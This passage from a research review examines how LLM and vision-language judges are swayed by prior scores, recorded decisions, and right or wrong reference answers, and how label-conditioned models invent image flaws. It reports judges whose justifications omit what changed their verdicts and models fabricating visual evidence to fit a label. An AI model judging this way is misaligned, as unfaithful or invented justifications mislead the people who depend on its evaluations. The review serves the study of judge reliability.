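Kapetanovic and colleagues call the effect anchoring, which usually means that an estimate shifts towards a number seen beforehand. On one creative-writing task, though, the value of the prior score hardly mattered. The probability that GPT-4.1 would give a 4 rose from 7% to almost 100% when the note appeared, whether the prior score was 1.0 or 3.9. On a summarisation task, each extra point in the prior score raised GPT-4.1's own score by about 0.27. Every prior score was also a failing one, so the judge may have inferred that the text probably had something wrong with it. The experiment can't separate that inference from the effect of the score's value, because the note always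 included the attempt number as well.

The same researchers also tested wrong labels on 441 business messages that people had classified as compliant, drifting from the rules or prohibited. An older classifier had got 222 of them wrong. GPT-4.1 corrected 21.6% of these errors when it judged the messages without seeing the classifier's answer, but only 11.3% when the prompt included that answer as an earlier verdict. For the other 219 messages, which the classifier had got right, the researchers supplied a wrong label, and GPT-4.1's accuracy fell from 76.3% to 68.5%. It switched to the supplied label on 17 of the 167 messages it had classified correctly without it.

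The judges in this study wrote rationales, but Kapetanovic and colleagues analysed only the scores and classifications. Their results therefore show that an earlier verdict can change a later one, but not whether the judge's rationale would mention that influence.

### Recorded decisions and warnings

In November, Yao, Chen and colleagues tested some of the newest models for *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026). Each model had to approve or deny a refund, warranty or similar request under written rules, and saw three past cases that were near-copies of the request. Changing only the recorded decisions on those cases from "deny" to "approve" raised DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. The increase was 28.2 points for Claude Haiku 5.5, 23.3 for GPT-6 Luna and 11.0 for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Yao and colleagues detected no shift towards the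 recorded decisions in Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Terra or GPT-6.1 Sol. These are averages, so shifts in opposite directions may partly cancel out. The researchers had also chosen requests that were close calls for DeepSeek.

In one request, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water in a rented flat ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek denied the request in all six attempts when the past cases were labelled "deny", and approved it in all six when the same cases were labelled "approve". One sampled explanation for approval cited a written rule and counted the hot water as an advertised amenity that did not work, as the rule required. It did not mention the past decisions, though this is only one example.

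Recorded decisions can also help. In cases where human annotators had settled on an answer, DeepSeek's agreement with them was 20.5 points higher when the recorded decisions matched that answer than when it was shown no past cases. When the recorded decisions contradicted the answer, agreement was 18.6 points lower than with no past cases. A judge that follows labels will look more accurate when the labels are right, even if it examines the case no more carefully.

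Telling a judge to ignore such information has mixed results. Yao and colleagues reduced DeepSeek's shift from 39.0 to 21.8 points by warning it that past decisions might be wrong, and to 29.1 points by telling it not to rely on them. In Kapetanovic and colleagues' test on business messages, a warning reduced the estimated loss of accuracy to zero. But when GPT-4.1 scored a summary, seeing the prior score and its accompanying note lowered its score by 0.46 points with a warning and 0.43 without one. Asking for step-by-step analysis increased the drop to 0.63.

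A warning can also make a judge disregard useful information. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026), judges checked texts against an incomplete record and missed faults that it did not cover. When warned that the record was incomplete, Gemini and GPT-5.5 caught most or all of those faults again, but they also went back to raising false alarms about as often as when they had only the texts. They seem to have stopped relying on the record altogether, even where it was right.

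Kapetanovic and colleagues recommend leaving irrelevant metadata out of the prompt where possible. But past cases may still influence the verdict even with their recorded decisions removed. When Yao and colleagues showed the cases without decisions, all six Claude and GPT models approved fewer requests after seeing cases that clearly deserved approval than after seeing cases that clearly deserved denial, by 13 to 41 points. Perhaps a borderline request looks weaker beside a strong one.

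## What does a judge do with a reference answer, right or wrong?

Developers give a judge a reference answer to rely on, unlike source names and earlier scores, which can sway a judge that would do better without them. If the reference for 17 × 24 is 408, the judge can compare each answer with 408 instead of multiplying, which avoids its own arithmetic mistakes. But if the reference is mistakenly 418, a judge that only compares will reject the right answer.

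Zhou, Arnold and colleagues (2025) argue in *Graders Should Cheat* that judges should be given extra information, because developers often need to evaluate models on problems that no available judge can reliably solve. They call this information privileged because the models under evaluation don't see it, though the judge always does. It can be a worked solution, question-specific marking guidelines, earlier human ratings or a description of an image.

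The gains were large on hard problems. In 136 comparisons of answers to Olympiad maths problems, the correlation between Claude 3.5 Sonnet's ratings and those of human experts rose from 0.34 to 0.71 when Claude had the written solution. A program that checked only the final answers reached 0.60, so Claude was probably using the working too. On Vibe-Eval, a set of 269 questions about images, Gemini judges with extra material agreed with the average of five human graders better than a single human grader did. Reference answers helped most, adding more than 0.20 to the correlation. Human graders also improved with the extra material, but by less.

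On RewardBench, Gemini 1.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 88.1% to 94.4%, but the added material was guidelines, not reference answers. A model wrote the chat and safety guidelines from 20 rated examples per subset, and the judge applied them to the whole subset. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning the preferences in that benchmark.

A reference can be true and still mislead a judge if it leaves out other correct answers. In *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), judges using references wrongly accepted 5 of 624 answers and wrongly rejected 66, mostly where the references were incomplete. On 26 correct answers that the reference-based labels had marked wrong, judges with only the references gave average scores of 0.29 to 0.34 out of 1, while judges with retrieved facts gave 0.65 to 0.78.

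Without a reference, a judge can answer the question itself and compare other answers with its own. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) found that this improved verdicts when the judge's own answer was right and worsened them when it was wrong.

### Swapping the reference

Researchers measure how much a judge relies on a reference answer by replacing the correct answer with a wrong one and keeping everything else the same.

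*Judges Follow the Reference* applies this swap test to tool calls, the structured requests an AI agent uses to set an alarm or book a hotel. The judge sees the user's request, part of the earlier exchange and one proposed value, and gives the probability that the value is correct. In one example, a user asked for an alarm at 5 in the afternoon, so the correct value was 17:00. A separate model wrote a reference that named 17:00 and quoted the user's words. The researchers then changed 17:00 to 15:00 in the reference and kept everything else, including the quotation.

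They report the results as AUROC, which measures how well a judge separates correct values from wrong ones. If one correct and one wrong value are picked at random, AUROC is the probability that the judge scores the correct one higher, with ties counting as half:

AUROC = P(correct value scores higher) + ½ P(scores are equal)

As a percentage, guessing gives 50 and perfect separation gives 100. Below 50, the judge tends to score wrong values above correct ones.

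Four judges had AUROCs between 92.16 and 99.91 on two benchmarks when given correct references. Replacing these with wrong references lowered the range to 42.63–77.92. The judges then accepted correct values 15 to 57 percentage points less often and wrong values 20 to 58 points more often.

The separate model wrote its references without seeing the proposed value. When the researchers instead let it see the value, it named a wrong value under test as the expected one in 6.6% of cases on one benchmark, up from 1.1%. One judge then accepted 18.4% of the wrong values there, up from 8.6%. Evidently, a model that sees the proposed value can fit its reference to that value, much as a writer who sees the label can fit a justification to it. Seeing the value still raised average AUROC on that benchmark, but lowered it on the other two.

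*Judging Against the Reference* seems to find the opposite. It tested 13 judges on factual questions from four datasets. Each question had a true reference and a false one, each with a matching one-sentence answer. Some false references were plausible, such as "glaciers" instead of "volcanoes" for what Iceland is made up of. Others were random answers of the same type, such as 126 instead of 10 for the number of University of California campuses.

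The researchers counted a verdict as accurate if it agreed with the supplied reference, even when that reference was false. On SciQ, a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% with random swaps of the reference, and from 99.1% to 77.1% with plausible swaps. They conclude that judges disregard a reference when it conflicts with their existing knowledge.

The results are more mixed when broken down by type of answer. The table shows how often six of the judges accepted each type on SciQ when the reference was false and random. When the reference was true, the same judges accepted at least 96% of true answers and fewer than 15% of false ones.

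| Judge | True answer accepted (%) | False answer matching the reference accepted (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14.5 | 14.0 |
| Qwen-3-30B | 16.1 | 14.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 57.9 | 30.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 76.9 | 47.1 |
| Qwen-3-30B, thinking | 25.4 | 94.4 |
| GPT-5 | 8.2 | 98.8 |

Given a false reference, GPT-4o rejected most true answers that disagreed with it and most false answers that agreed with it. It behaved as if an answer had to fit both the reference and its own knowledge, which almost no answer could do. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen-2.5-72B came closer to ignoring the reference, since they accepted most true answers that contradicted it. GPT-5 followed the false reference almost completely. The study counts that as success, but if the reference were wrong by mistake, GPT-5 would have passed nearly every false answer that repeated it.

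The third benchmark in *Judges Follow the Reference*, which covers financial queries, shows a pattern like GPT-4o's. The researchers made its wrong values by rule, for example by moving a year. Without a reference, the judges accepted at most 11% of these wrong values. After the swap, that acceptance rate rose by at most 20 points, but three of the four judges' acceptance of correct values fell by 26 to 73 points. For some judges, then, a false reference lowers acceptance of correct answers more than it raises acceptance of wrong ones.

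### Does the judge already know, and can it check?

The two studies disagree partly because they score verdicts differently. The rest of the disagreement may depend on whether the judge has its own belief about the answer. The evidence for this is strongest on factual questions. When *Judging Against the Reference* replaced the reference with the judge's own wrong answer, the loss of accuracy nearly disappeared, so the judges could follow a false reference if they already believed it. The loss was also larger for facts that never change than for fast-changing ones, about which a model is likely to be less sure.

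Random swaps may exaggerate the role of belief, though, because some of them produce absurd references. A judge can tell that there aren't 126 University of California campuses without knowing how many there are, and it may then treat the reference as a data error.

In tool calls, the judge often has no prior belief about the correct value. It can't know a particular rental car's ID from its training, so it has to find the ID in the text. *Judges Follow the Reference* tested what happens when it can't, by moving the correct value past the point where the judge's input was cut off and leaving a wrong value in view. AUROCs had ranged from 91.89 to 99.88, and they fell to between 39.80 and 49.03. When three of the judges then received the full history, their AUROCs recovered to at least 98. These judges could check a value when their input included the evidence, at least when no reference contradicted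 it.

Judges sometimes follow a reference even when they already have a belief or can check the answer. When the references in tool calls were swapped, judges' acceptance of correct values they had accepted without a reference fell by 11 to 54 points. In the alarm example, a judge called Jev gave 17:00 a probability of 0.98 and 15:00 a probability of 0.06 when it had no reference. With the swapped reference, it gave them 0.41 and 0.97, although it could see the words "5 in the afternoon" both times. This example is extreme, since all four judges reversed both verdicts on only 14 of 749 arguments.

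Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, had five stronger models mark answers to 1,151 school and textbook physics questions. The models marked with no solution, with the correct solution, and with a solution containing a deliberate error, such as a flipped sign or a doubled number. GPT-5.2's marks differed from the human marks by an average of 13.1% of the marks available with no solution, 8.3% with the correct one and 38.1% with the false one. For Gemini 3 Pro, the figures were 9.2%, 7.0% and 21.6%.

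These models could mark fairly well unaided, but a false solution made all five much worse. Their ranking of the answers worsened less, so they still tended to give better answers higher marks. On the 652 questions where people had awarded full marks, the average error with a false solution was roughly 29% to 60%, so the models were marking down correct work. Some of this is due to the prompt, which told them to compare each answer with the solution and to be strict, although it also allowed credit for a clearly correct alternative method.

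So a judge that can check an answer may not do so when it has a reference. The physics models returned only a mark, and the tool-call judges ran with thinking mode off, so neither could reason in writing about a conflict with the reference.

More reasoning doesn't reliably make a judge more independent of the reference either. As the table shows, the thinking version of Qwen-3-30B accepted far more false answers that matched the reference than the ordinary version. Asking GPT-4o to reason step by step had the opposite effect with random swaps on SciQ, where its loss of accuracy grew from 48.7 to 66.2 points. Telling it to rely solely on the reference reduced the loss to 34.1 points.

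Experiments on factual questions support the view that a judge's belief influences its verdict. Extending this to tool calls and physics is a conjecture, because no study here varied both the strength of the judge's belief and its ability to check on the same items. The verdicts overturned by swapped references may have been weakly held, which would fit the belief account, but Jev's 0.98 for 17:00 suggests that some were not.

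### Do the explanations mention the reference?

Suppose a judge rejects the answer 408 because the reference is 418. The justification "This differs from the reference" would be faithful and would let a reader check the reference, whereas "This contains a carrying error" would be a rationalisation.

The studies that most clearly show judges following false references don't reveal what justifications those judges would write. The judges in *Judges Follow the Reference* gave only a probability, and those tested by Yeadon and colleagues gave only a mark.

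*Judging Against the Reference* examines 50 cases in which step-by-step reasoning changed GPT-4o's verdict from one that followed the reference to one that didn't. In all 50, GPT-4o's reasoning openly overruled the reference. One question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the false reference and the answer being judged were both the actor Bing Russell. GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan, so its justification was candid about why it rejected the answer. Because the researchers chose only cases where the verdict had changed in this way, the result is not an estimate of how often judges are candid.

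*What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, the study of incomplete records mentioned earlier, provides the closest evidence on judges that go along with a wrong source. Its judges checked whether an answer cited an internet standard that a newer one had replaced. They saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both documents, and in some runs they also saw a line from a record. For 24 of the outdated citations, that line wrongly listed the old standard as still in force. The judges had to return a verdict and choose a reason for each fault from a fixed list. In a later run, the researchers added an option to report that the record and the documents disagreed.

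| Judge | Caught from the documents alone | Caught with the record | Misses with no fault reported | Conflicts reported when offered the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 23 of 23 | 14 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 15 of 15 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 13 of 15 | 0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 24 of 24 | 3 |

The judges made no comment on most of the faults they missed, and they never mentioned for any of them that the record conflicted with the documents. Gemini could evidently detect many of these conflicts, because it reported 14 of them once it had the option. The lack of that option does not explain the other three judges' silence. Even when the record truthfully stated that it contained no replacement for the old standard, Gemini caught only 6 of the 24 faults and GPT-5.5 caught 10.

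This omission resembles what Marioriyad and colleagues found with dates and source names, which changed verdicts without appearing in the justifications. The comparison is loose, because a line in a record is not quite a reference answer and choosing from a list of reasons is not the same as writing a justification. Judges may be more likely to mention a reference when they reject it than when they defer to it, but the evidence on rejection and the evidence on deference come from different models doing different tasks.

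## What do vision-language models claim to see when they are told the label?

Vision-language models accept images as well as text. Developers use them to judge whether a photograph is genuine, whether a picture is persuasive, or whether an answer to a question about a picture is correct. Their justifications contain claims that a reader can check by looking at the picture, such as "the man's right hand has six fingers." These claims are easier to refute than "Answer A is clearer," so researchers can count the ones that a model has made up.

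He, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Believing without Seeing*, automated this check. One model turns an explanation into yes-or-no questions about the details it mentions, and another model answers them while looking at the image. The first score is

visual fidelity = questions with the answer "yes" / all questions

In one example, the model was asked the time of day in a photo of a building with a clock. It answered "noon", citing the clock and shadows that suggested the sun was at its peak. The correct answer was "afternoon", and the explanation scored 0.50.

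The clock was really there, but the explanation never gave the time on it, so this true detail did nothing to separate noon from afternoon. A second score covers that kind of failure. A model removes the possible answers from the explanation, and another estimates the probability that the remaining text implies each of them:

contrastiveness = P(text implies the chosen answer) / sum of P(text implies each answer)

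The probabilities were 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and almost zero for the rest, which gives 0.57. On a set of common-sense questions, averaged over three models, explanations of correct answers scored 0.12 higher on visual fidelity and 0.26 higher on contrastiveness than explanations of wrong answers. Checking the details would therefore catch some wrong answers but miss many others.

It also doesn't settle whether an explanation is faithful. A model that misreads a hand may report six fingers because it computed that count from the pixels, so a false claim can be faithful. A model can also cite a real flaw that played no part in its verdict.

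In 2016, Lisa Anne Hendricks and colleagues built a system that explained why a bird in a photograph belonged to a particular species. The part that wrote the explanation was given both the photograph and the species. Such a system can mention features that are typical of the species but absent from the photograph. In 2018, they added a second model to check whether each phrase matched something in the image.

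### Asking for flaws in a fake

Detectors of AI-generated images now raise the same problem on a much larger scale. Whoever generates an image knows it is fake, so labels are plentiful, but few come with written reasons. Developers therefore tell a strong model that an image is fake and ask it for the evidence.

A good fake picture may have no visible flaw, in which case the label "fake" is correct but no honest description of the picture can justify it. This problem doesn't arise when a model is shown the answer to 17 × 24, because the correct answer always has a valid derivation.

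In *ForenX*, Tan, Wang and colleagues (2025) gave the writing model more than the label. Annotators drew boxes around the unrealistic parts of 2,215 images generated by Midjourney and described what was wrong. The researchers then told GPT-4 Vision, an early image-reading model from OpenAI, that each image was AI-generated, gave it the annotators' remarks, and asked it to summarize the evidence.

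In a sample case from Tan and colleagues, a man in a suit holds a phone. The annotators wrote that his eyes don't match, his skin is too smooth, his right hand has six fingers and his phone is too long. GPT-4 Vision's summary included the phone but not the fingers. It added that the lapels "may show some inconsistency" and that unclear patterns or inconsistent shadows could be signs of AI. The team left out some annotations to comply with OpenAI's restrictions, which may explain what is missing but not what was added. Most of the additions would fit almost any fake image, so they depend almost entirely on the label rather than the picture.

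Tan and colleagues trained their detector partly on these summaries, and they acknowledge its mistakes. For one picture of a car, it wrote that the steering wheel was on the right, and that this suggested the image was AI-generated because cars in the United States and Japan have the wheel on the left. According to the researchers, the wheel was not on the right. The claim about Japan was also wrong, since cars there normally have the wheel on the right.

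Narang, Kuckreja and colleagues (2026) went further in *XPlainVerse* and gave the writing model nearly all the information about each edit. They used image-editing models to alter real photographs, for example by adding an object or changing someone's expression. The writing model then received the altered image, the original, the editing instruction and a list of the differences between the two images. Other models had first checked whether each edit was visible and free of prominent unintended changes. This check left about 265,000 of 609,000 candidates, and without it the writing model would have explained many edits that never happened.

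A writer that can compare the altered image with the original has less reason to invent a flaw, because it can describe a real change. But the student sees only the altered image. Suppose an editing model removed a dog from a lawn and filled the gap convincingly. The writer can see where the dog was, but the student has only the remaining grass, which shows no sign of the edit. As with any hidden label, the student can then learn only how often writers report such edits in images of lawns.

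Some of the images in XPlainVerse may be like that. When people classified the retained fakes, they called 46.1% manipulated and 44.9% real, which was close to their verdicts on genuine photographs. They may have missed small flaws that would be obvious once pointed out, but annotators who had both pictures and were told to describe evidence visible in the fake itself didn't agree closely. When five of them described the same ten images, their agreement was 0.50 on what had changed and 0.44 on the visible evidence.

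Narang and colleagues nevertheless found that raters preferred the detailed machine-written explanations to human-written ones in 61.8% of comparisons and the human ones in 30.0%. The gap was similar when raters judged only how well the text fitted the image. So readers can judge label-conditioned text to be a good description of an image, but these ratings don't measure whether a detector could have found the same evidence without the original.

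### One proposed flaw in four

In *Defake-o3*, Deng, Zhan and colleagues (2026) had people check every specific flaw proposed by a model that had been told the label, which gives the most direct count of how often such a model is wrong.

Google's Gemini 3 Pro was given 8,000 real and 8,000 fake images, each with a hint stating the correct verdict. The prompt told the model to "behave as if you don't know this hint" until it gave its verdict. Gemini had to look at the whole image, zoom in on up to five areas, and return its reasoning, a general remark about the image and a verdict. For fakes, it could also list specific flaws and draw a box around each one. The prompt described common faults, such as garbled text and deformed hands, but allowed Gemini to give only the general remark if it found no clear flaw, so the model did not have to invent one.

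Deng and colleagues revealed the label to speed up annotation, and they describe three typical failures in the resulting descriptions. Some descriptions were unrelated to the contents of the box. Others contradicted the contents, calling legible text garbled or a normal hand deformed. Other failed descriptions were too weak to count as evidence, such as those citing smooth skin, which also appears in retouched photographs of real people. The first two kinds fail on visual fidelity and the third on something close to contrastiveness.

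Reviewers counted a claim as valid only if it accurately described the contents of the box and the flaw was specific to AI generation. Three of the six reviewers judged each claim independently. Deng and colleagues mixed in claims about real images, including some they had made up. If reviewers accepted more than 5% of these in a batch of about 1,000, they had to redo the whole batch.

Gemini proposed about 2.4 specific flaws per fake image, or roughly 19,000 in all. The three reviewers accepted 74.99% of them by majority vote, and all three agreed on 89.43% of the claims.

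One in four is a high failure rate for text that was about to become training data. The failures include true but unspecific claims as well as invented ones, and Deng and colleagues don't give the share of each. The reviewers may also have missed some inventions. They were tested against the 5% limit on real images, whereas a fake usually contains something odd, which makes a wrong complaint about it easier to believe.

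A larger gap is that Gemini never did the same task without the hint, so some of the rejected claims may be misreadings it would have made anyway. *FORGE* (Kundu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) provides a rough comparison, measuring how often finished detectors make false claims when they aren't told the label. The table shows the percentage of claims about particular features, such as the eyes or the lighting, that human annotations did not support.

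| Detector | Altered faces | Fully generated content |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma2, untrained for the task | 71.2 | 66.4 |
| FakeShield | 40.2 | 42.1 |
| PaliGemma2, fine-tuned | 31.5 | 33.8 |
| FORGE | 14.3 | 17.2 |

These rates and the 25% measure different things. A true claim that the annotators did not record counts as unsupported here, while Deng and colleagues' reviewers looked at each claim afresh. Gemini 3 Pro is also a much stronger model than PaliGemma2. Still, three of the four detectors made unsupported claims more than 25% of the time, so vision-language models invent visual evidence even when they are given no label to justify.

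FORGE, a version of PaliGemma2, adds a second image encoder trained to preserve fine local detail that the usual encoder tends to lose. This addition roughly halved the rate of unsupported claims, so part of the problem is that these models don't pick up small details well. Telling such a model that an image is fake could make unsupported claims more common, since the label implies that there is a flaw and the model has to guess where.

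### What a student learns from invented flaws

If Deng and colleagues had only deleted the rejected claims from their training text, Gemini's reasoning would still have referred to them. So they gave the image, the original output and the reviewers' decisions to a second model, Gemini 3 Flash. It rewrote the reasoning to stop treating the rejected flaws as decisive, but was required to keep the same verdict.

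The rewritten text agrees with what people could see in the image, but it doesn't describe how a judge reached a verdict. The first model wrote it already knowing the verdict, and the second revised it to support the same verdict with less evidence.

Deng and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, on this text without the hint. For comparison, they fine-tuned another copy on text that still included the rejected claims. They tested both on 2,000 real images and 2,000 fakes from ten recent generators. The last row shows the first model after further training by reinforcement learning.

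| Training | Real images recognised (%) | Fakes recognised (%) | Overall (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected claims left in | 83.6 | 91.6 | 87.6 |
| Rejected claims removed | 88.3 | 90.4 | 89.4 |
| Removed, then reinforcement learning | 90.2 | 94.5 | 92.3 |

Removing the bad evidence cut the share of real photographs that the detector called fake from 16.4% to 11.7%. One would expect this, because a student trained on many complaints about normal hands will also find fault with hands in genuine photographs. The detector became slightly worse at recognising fakes, and its accuracy on images similar to the training set fell from 98.4% to 97.2%. These results are at least some evidence that bad reasons damage verdicts. This was hard to tell for judges of text, because most experiments measured either the verdicts or the reasons, but not both.

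The reviewers' votes had a second use. Deng and colleagues trained another copy of the same model as an evidence verifier, which receives the image, the boxed area and the claim, and returns a score s between 0 and 1. If m of the three reviewers accepted a claim, its target is y = m/3, and training minimises

loss = −y log s − (1 − y) log(1 − s)

A claim that split the reviewers two to one therefore pulls the score towards 0.67, so the verifier learns both whether a claim passed and how doubtful it is.

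During reinforcement learning, the detector earned a point for a correct verdict. When it said "fake", it also earned or lost reward for its evidence. Half of this came from overlap with the reviewed claims, in wording and in the area of the image they covered, and half came from the verifier. For each claim, the verifier's part is

r = −1 if s < 0.5, and (s − 0.5)/0.5 otherwise

Every penalty counts in full, but only the best positive claim and half of the second-best add to the reward. Two claims with scores of 0.9 and 0.8 earn 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 1.1. A third claim with a score of 0.3 would reduce the total to 0.1, and a third with a score of 0.7 would add nothing. Giving no specific flaws earns zero, so a detector that can't find a flaw is better off listing none than guessing. RM-R1 and DeepSeek-GRM, by contrast, earned the same reward for a correct verdict regardless of the reasons they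 gave.

The verifier helped the detector find the right places. The overlap between the detector's boxes and the reviewed boxes, measured as the area they shared divided by the total area they covered, was 0.311 with both sources of reward, 0.252 without the verifier and 0.195 with the verifier alone. The verifier is evidently useful alongside the other source of reward but works poorly by itself, perhaps because a detector can satisfy it with claims that reviewers never saw but would accept.

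The accuracy figures are less reliable. As the verifier's share of the evidence reward rose from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, accuracy was 98.6%, 96.2%, 99.2%, 91.0% and 98.4%. No plausible effect of the verifier would rise and fall like this, so training runs probably differ by several points by chance. The 4.7-point drop in the rate of real photographs wrongly called fake is also uncertain until someone replicates it.

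The reviewers checked only the specific flaws listed in the text, not the general remark about the whole image. Of six sample outputs from the finished detector, four describe the image as "hyper-realistic, overly smooth", which is close to the complaint about smooth skin that reviewers were told to reject. Deng and colleagues call only the specific flaws verifiable evidence, but users also read the general remark, which comes first.

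### Similar words with and without the label

There is also evidence that seeing the label makes little difference to the explanations. In *Can MLLMs Reason About Visual Persuasion?*, those written with and without the label were 91.6% similar in meaning, though only in cases that the teacher model had judged correctly unaided.

Even for those cases, the figure is less informative than it seems. Both explanations describe the same picture and the same message, so they would share much of their vocabulary even if they gave different reasons. To interpret the figure, one would need to know how similar two explanations are when they support opposite verdicts on the same picture. For example, "the fingers are deformed" and "the fingers are normal" are similar sentences, but a reviewer would reject one of them.

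Similarly worded justifications can also have different causes. One of the study's examples pairs a picture of a well-equipped kitchen with the message "Make coffee at home". A model called the picture persuasive because it contained a coffee machine, although people had found it unpersuasive. The researchers identify this as a general shortcut, in which models treat any object related to the message as proof that the picture persuades. A model that hasn't seen the label might reach its verdict because of the coffee machine, while a model that has seen the label "persuasive" might add the machine afterwards as a reason, and both could produce the same text.

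Training on label-conditioned explanations did not visibly reduce the accuracy of verdicts in this study. The researchers asked for several kinds of explanation for each picture, including some that had to give evidence against the verdict and some that had to discuss small details rather than the whole scene. Student models trained on these explanations scored between 72.5% and 75.7%, compared with 72.1% to 74.6% for students trained on labels alone. When the label-only students had to explain themselves before answering, their accuracy fell by 5.5 to 9.4 points, so the explanations did teach something that the labels did not.

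Training on explanations had mixed effects on faithfulness. Students described the images more accurately, and their verdicts agreed more often with their explanations. But these gains involved a trade-off with a third measure, which tests whether the verdict responds when the visual evidence named in the explanation changes. Of the three measures, this one comes closest to testing whether the evidence determined the verdict. A student can evidently learn to cite real details and give verdicts that agree with them without basing its verdicts on those details.

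### Answer first or explanation first

If a model writes its answer first, the explanation that follows cannot have influenced it. Liang, Rippe and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation-Driven Vision-Language Reasoning via Generation Order Interventions*, used this fact as a test. In September 2026 they published results for two older models with 7 billion parameters, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-1.5. The prompts were the same except for whether the model had to give its answer or a short explanation first. Their measure is

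consistency = cases with the same answer in both orders / all cases

In one task, the model decides whether a picture supports a sentence, contradicts it or leaves it open. Order mattered most for contradictions. The table gives the consistency in percent and the F1 scores for these cases. F1 combines missed contradictions and false alarms into one score out of 100.

| Model | Explanation first | Answer first | Consistency |
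|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before training | 79.2 | 52.1 | 58.1 |
| Qwen, after training | 87.4 | 88.4 | 93.5 |
| LLaVA, before training | 62.4 | 75.6 | 63.5 |
| LLaVA, after training | 83.5 | 86.4 | 92.4 |

Before training, writing the explanation first helped Qwen a great deal and hurt LLaVA. After training, the order hardly mattered for either.

Liang and colleagues reason that if explanations reflect how a model reaches its answer, it should matter little whether they come before or after the answer, so a large gap between the two orders is a sign that the explanations are not grounded in the decision. For Qwen, the opposite reading is at least as plausible, because its answers changed when it explained first, which suggests that the explanation influenced them. High consistency could mean that the model settles on its answer before writing anything and that the explanation never matters.

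LLaVA is an extreme example. When it had to match a caption to one of two images, it almost always picked the first, so it was right about 95% of the time when the first image was correct and 0.8% of the time when the second was. Its consistency was 94.6% and 98.7%, although its explanations can have had almost nothing to do with its choices. Liang and colleagues describe the predictions as stable but biased.

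For the sentence task, Qwen wrote 100,000 training explanations with the correct label in view, and the researchers checked that they led to the right label when the explanation came first. An explanation that gives the label away would pass that check easily. The researchers didn't train another student on labels alone or on explanations written without seeing the label, so we can't attribute the gain in consistency to the explanations. Two sets of answers that are both nearly 90% correct also have to agree most of the time.

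Better answers did not always come with better explanations. One test question asks what the orange vehicles in a photo of an airport are for. After training, LLaVA gave the correct answer, "air traffic", but when it answered before explaining, its explanation described the vehicles as shuttles that carry passengers.

### Judges that can look for themselves

Human review of 19,000 claims is expensive, and it would be cheaper to have another vision-language model do it. In October, Cai, Wang and colleagues (2026) published evidence that such a model may accept an invented flaw even though it can look at the image, in *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges*. They asked 14 models whether an answer to a question about an image was correct, first without an explanation and then with an ordinary, plausible one that supported the answer.

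The judges rejected 42.4% of the wrong answers without explanations and 29.7% with them. Deliberately persuasive arguments had no greater effect on average, so an explanation can mislead judges even if its writer doesn't intend to deceive them. The judges also rejected fewer of the correct answers, 12.6% instead of 23.3%. Their overall accuracy therefore dropped by less than two points, and anyone who looked only at accuracy would miss the problem. On average, the judges became more willing to accept an answer without getting better or worse at telling right from wrong.

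Generic, irrelevant text did not have this effect, and an explanation taken from a different question made judges less likely to accept the answer. Judges seem to respond to specific support for the answer they are grading, which is what a model that has been told the label supplies. Two models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna, rejected more wrong answers with explanations than without, although explanations misled Luna on a second set of images. Telling judges to be conservative, or to answer the question themselves first, helped on average but made little difference for some judges.

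In a further test, Cai and colleagues drew a red box around the object that the answer named. Twelve judges had rejected 73.0% of wrong answers without an explanation and 57.5% with one, and adding the box lowered the rejection rate to 50.3%. Boxes make the claims in *Defake-o3* easy for a person to check, but a box around a real object seems to make an AI judge more likely to accept a false statement about it.

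This affects how much one can conclude from Deng and colleagues' evaluation. They compared their detector's claims with human-reviewed ones for images similar to the training set, but relied on three AI judges for images from newer generators. On their own, these judges called 24%, 35% and 7% of the fake images fake. After reading a single claim from the detector, they called the image fake in 64%, 59% and 82% of cases. The researchers count each such verdict as a success for the evidence, but every image in the test was fake, so even a false claim counted as a success if a judge believed it.

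The averages also hide large differences between prompts. With the plainest of three prompts, a single claim led the judges to answer "fake" in 88%, 73% and 95% of cases. When the prompt warned that the evidence might be misleading, the figures were 28%, 33% and 58%. The warning may have led the judges to reject the false claims specifically, or made them less likely to accept any claim, true or false. Running the same test on real photographs, with invented flaws, would distinguish these explanations.

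## How can rationalisation be detected?

Checking a justification against the material, as reviewers did with the proposed flaws in fake images, can show that a stated reason is false, but not whether it influenced the verdict. A judge can also rationalise using only true reasons, so detecting rationalisation requires other tests, and the choice of test depends on access to the judge. Anyone who has the finished text can analyse it. Someone who can also run the judge can change its input and see whether the verdict changes, and someone with the model's weights can examine its activations as it runs. Researchers developed most of these tests on models that answer questions, so applying them to judges is largely an extrapolation.

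### What the text gives away

The simplest test of a justification's text is whether a reader can recover the verdict from it without seeing the material that was judged. *e-SNLI* (Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2018) applied this test to explanations by people who had been told the answer. It started from about 570,000 pairs of sentences, each labelled by whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. More than 6,000 crowdworkers saw the sentences and the label, highlighted the words that mattered and wrote an explanation.

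Some workers used templates to write their explanations. A common one for the "leaves it open" label was "Just because [first sentence] doesn't mean [second sentence]", which reveals the label without giving a reason. Camburu and colleagues searched for such templates and had workers redo the 11% of explanations that matched. They also trained a program to predict the label from the explanation alone, and it was right 96.83% of the time.

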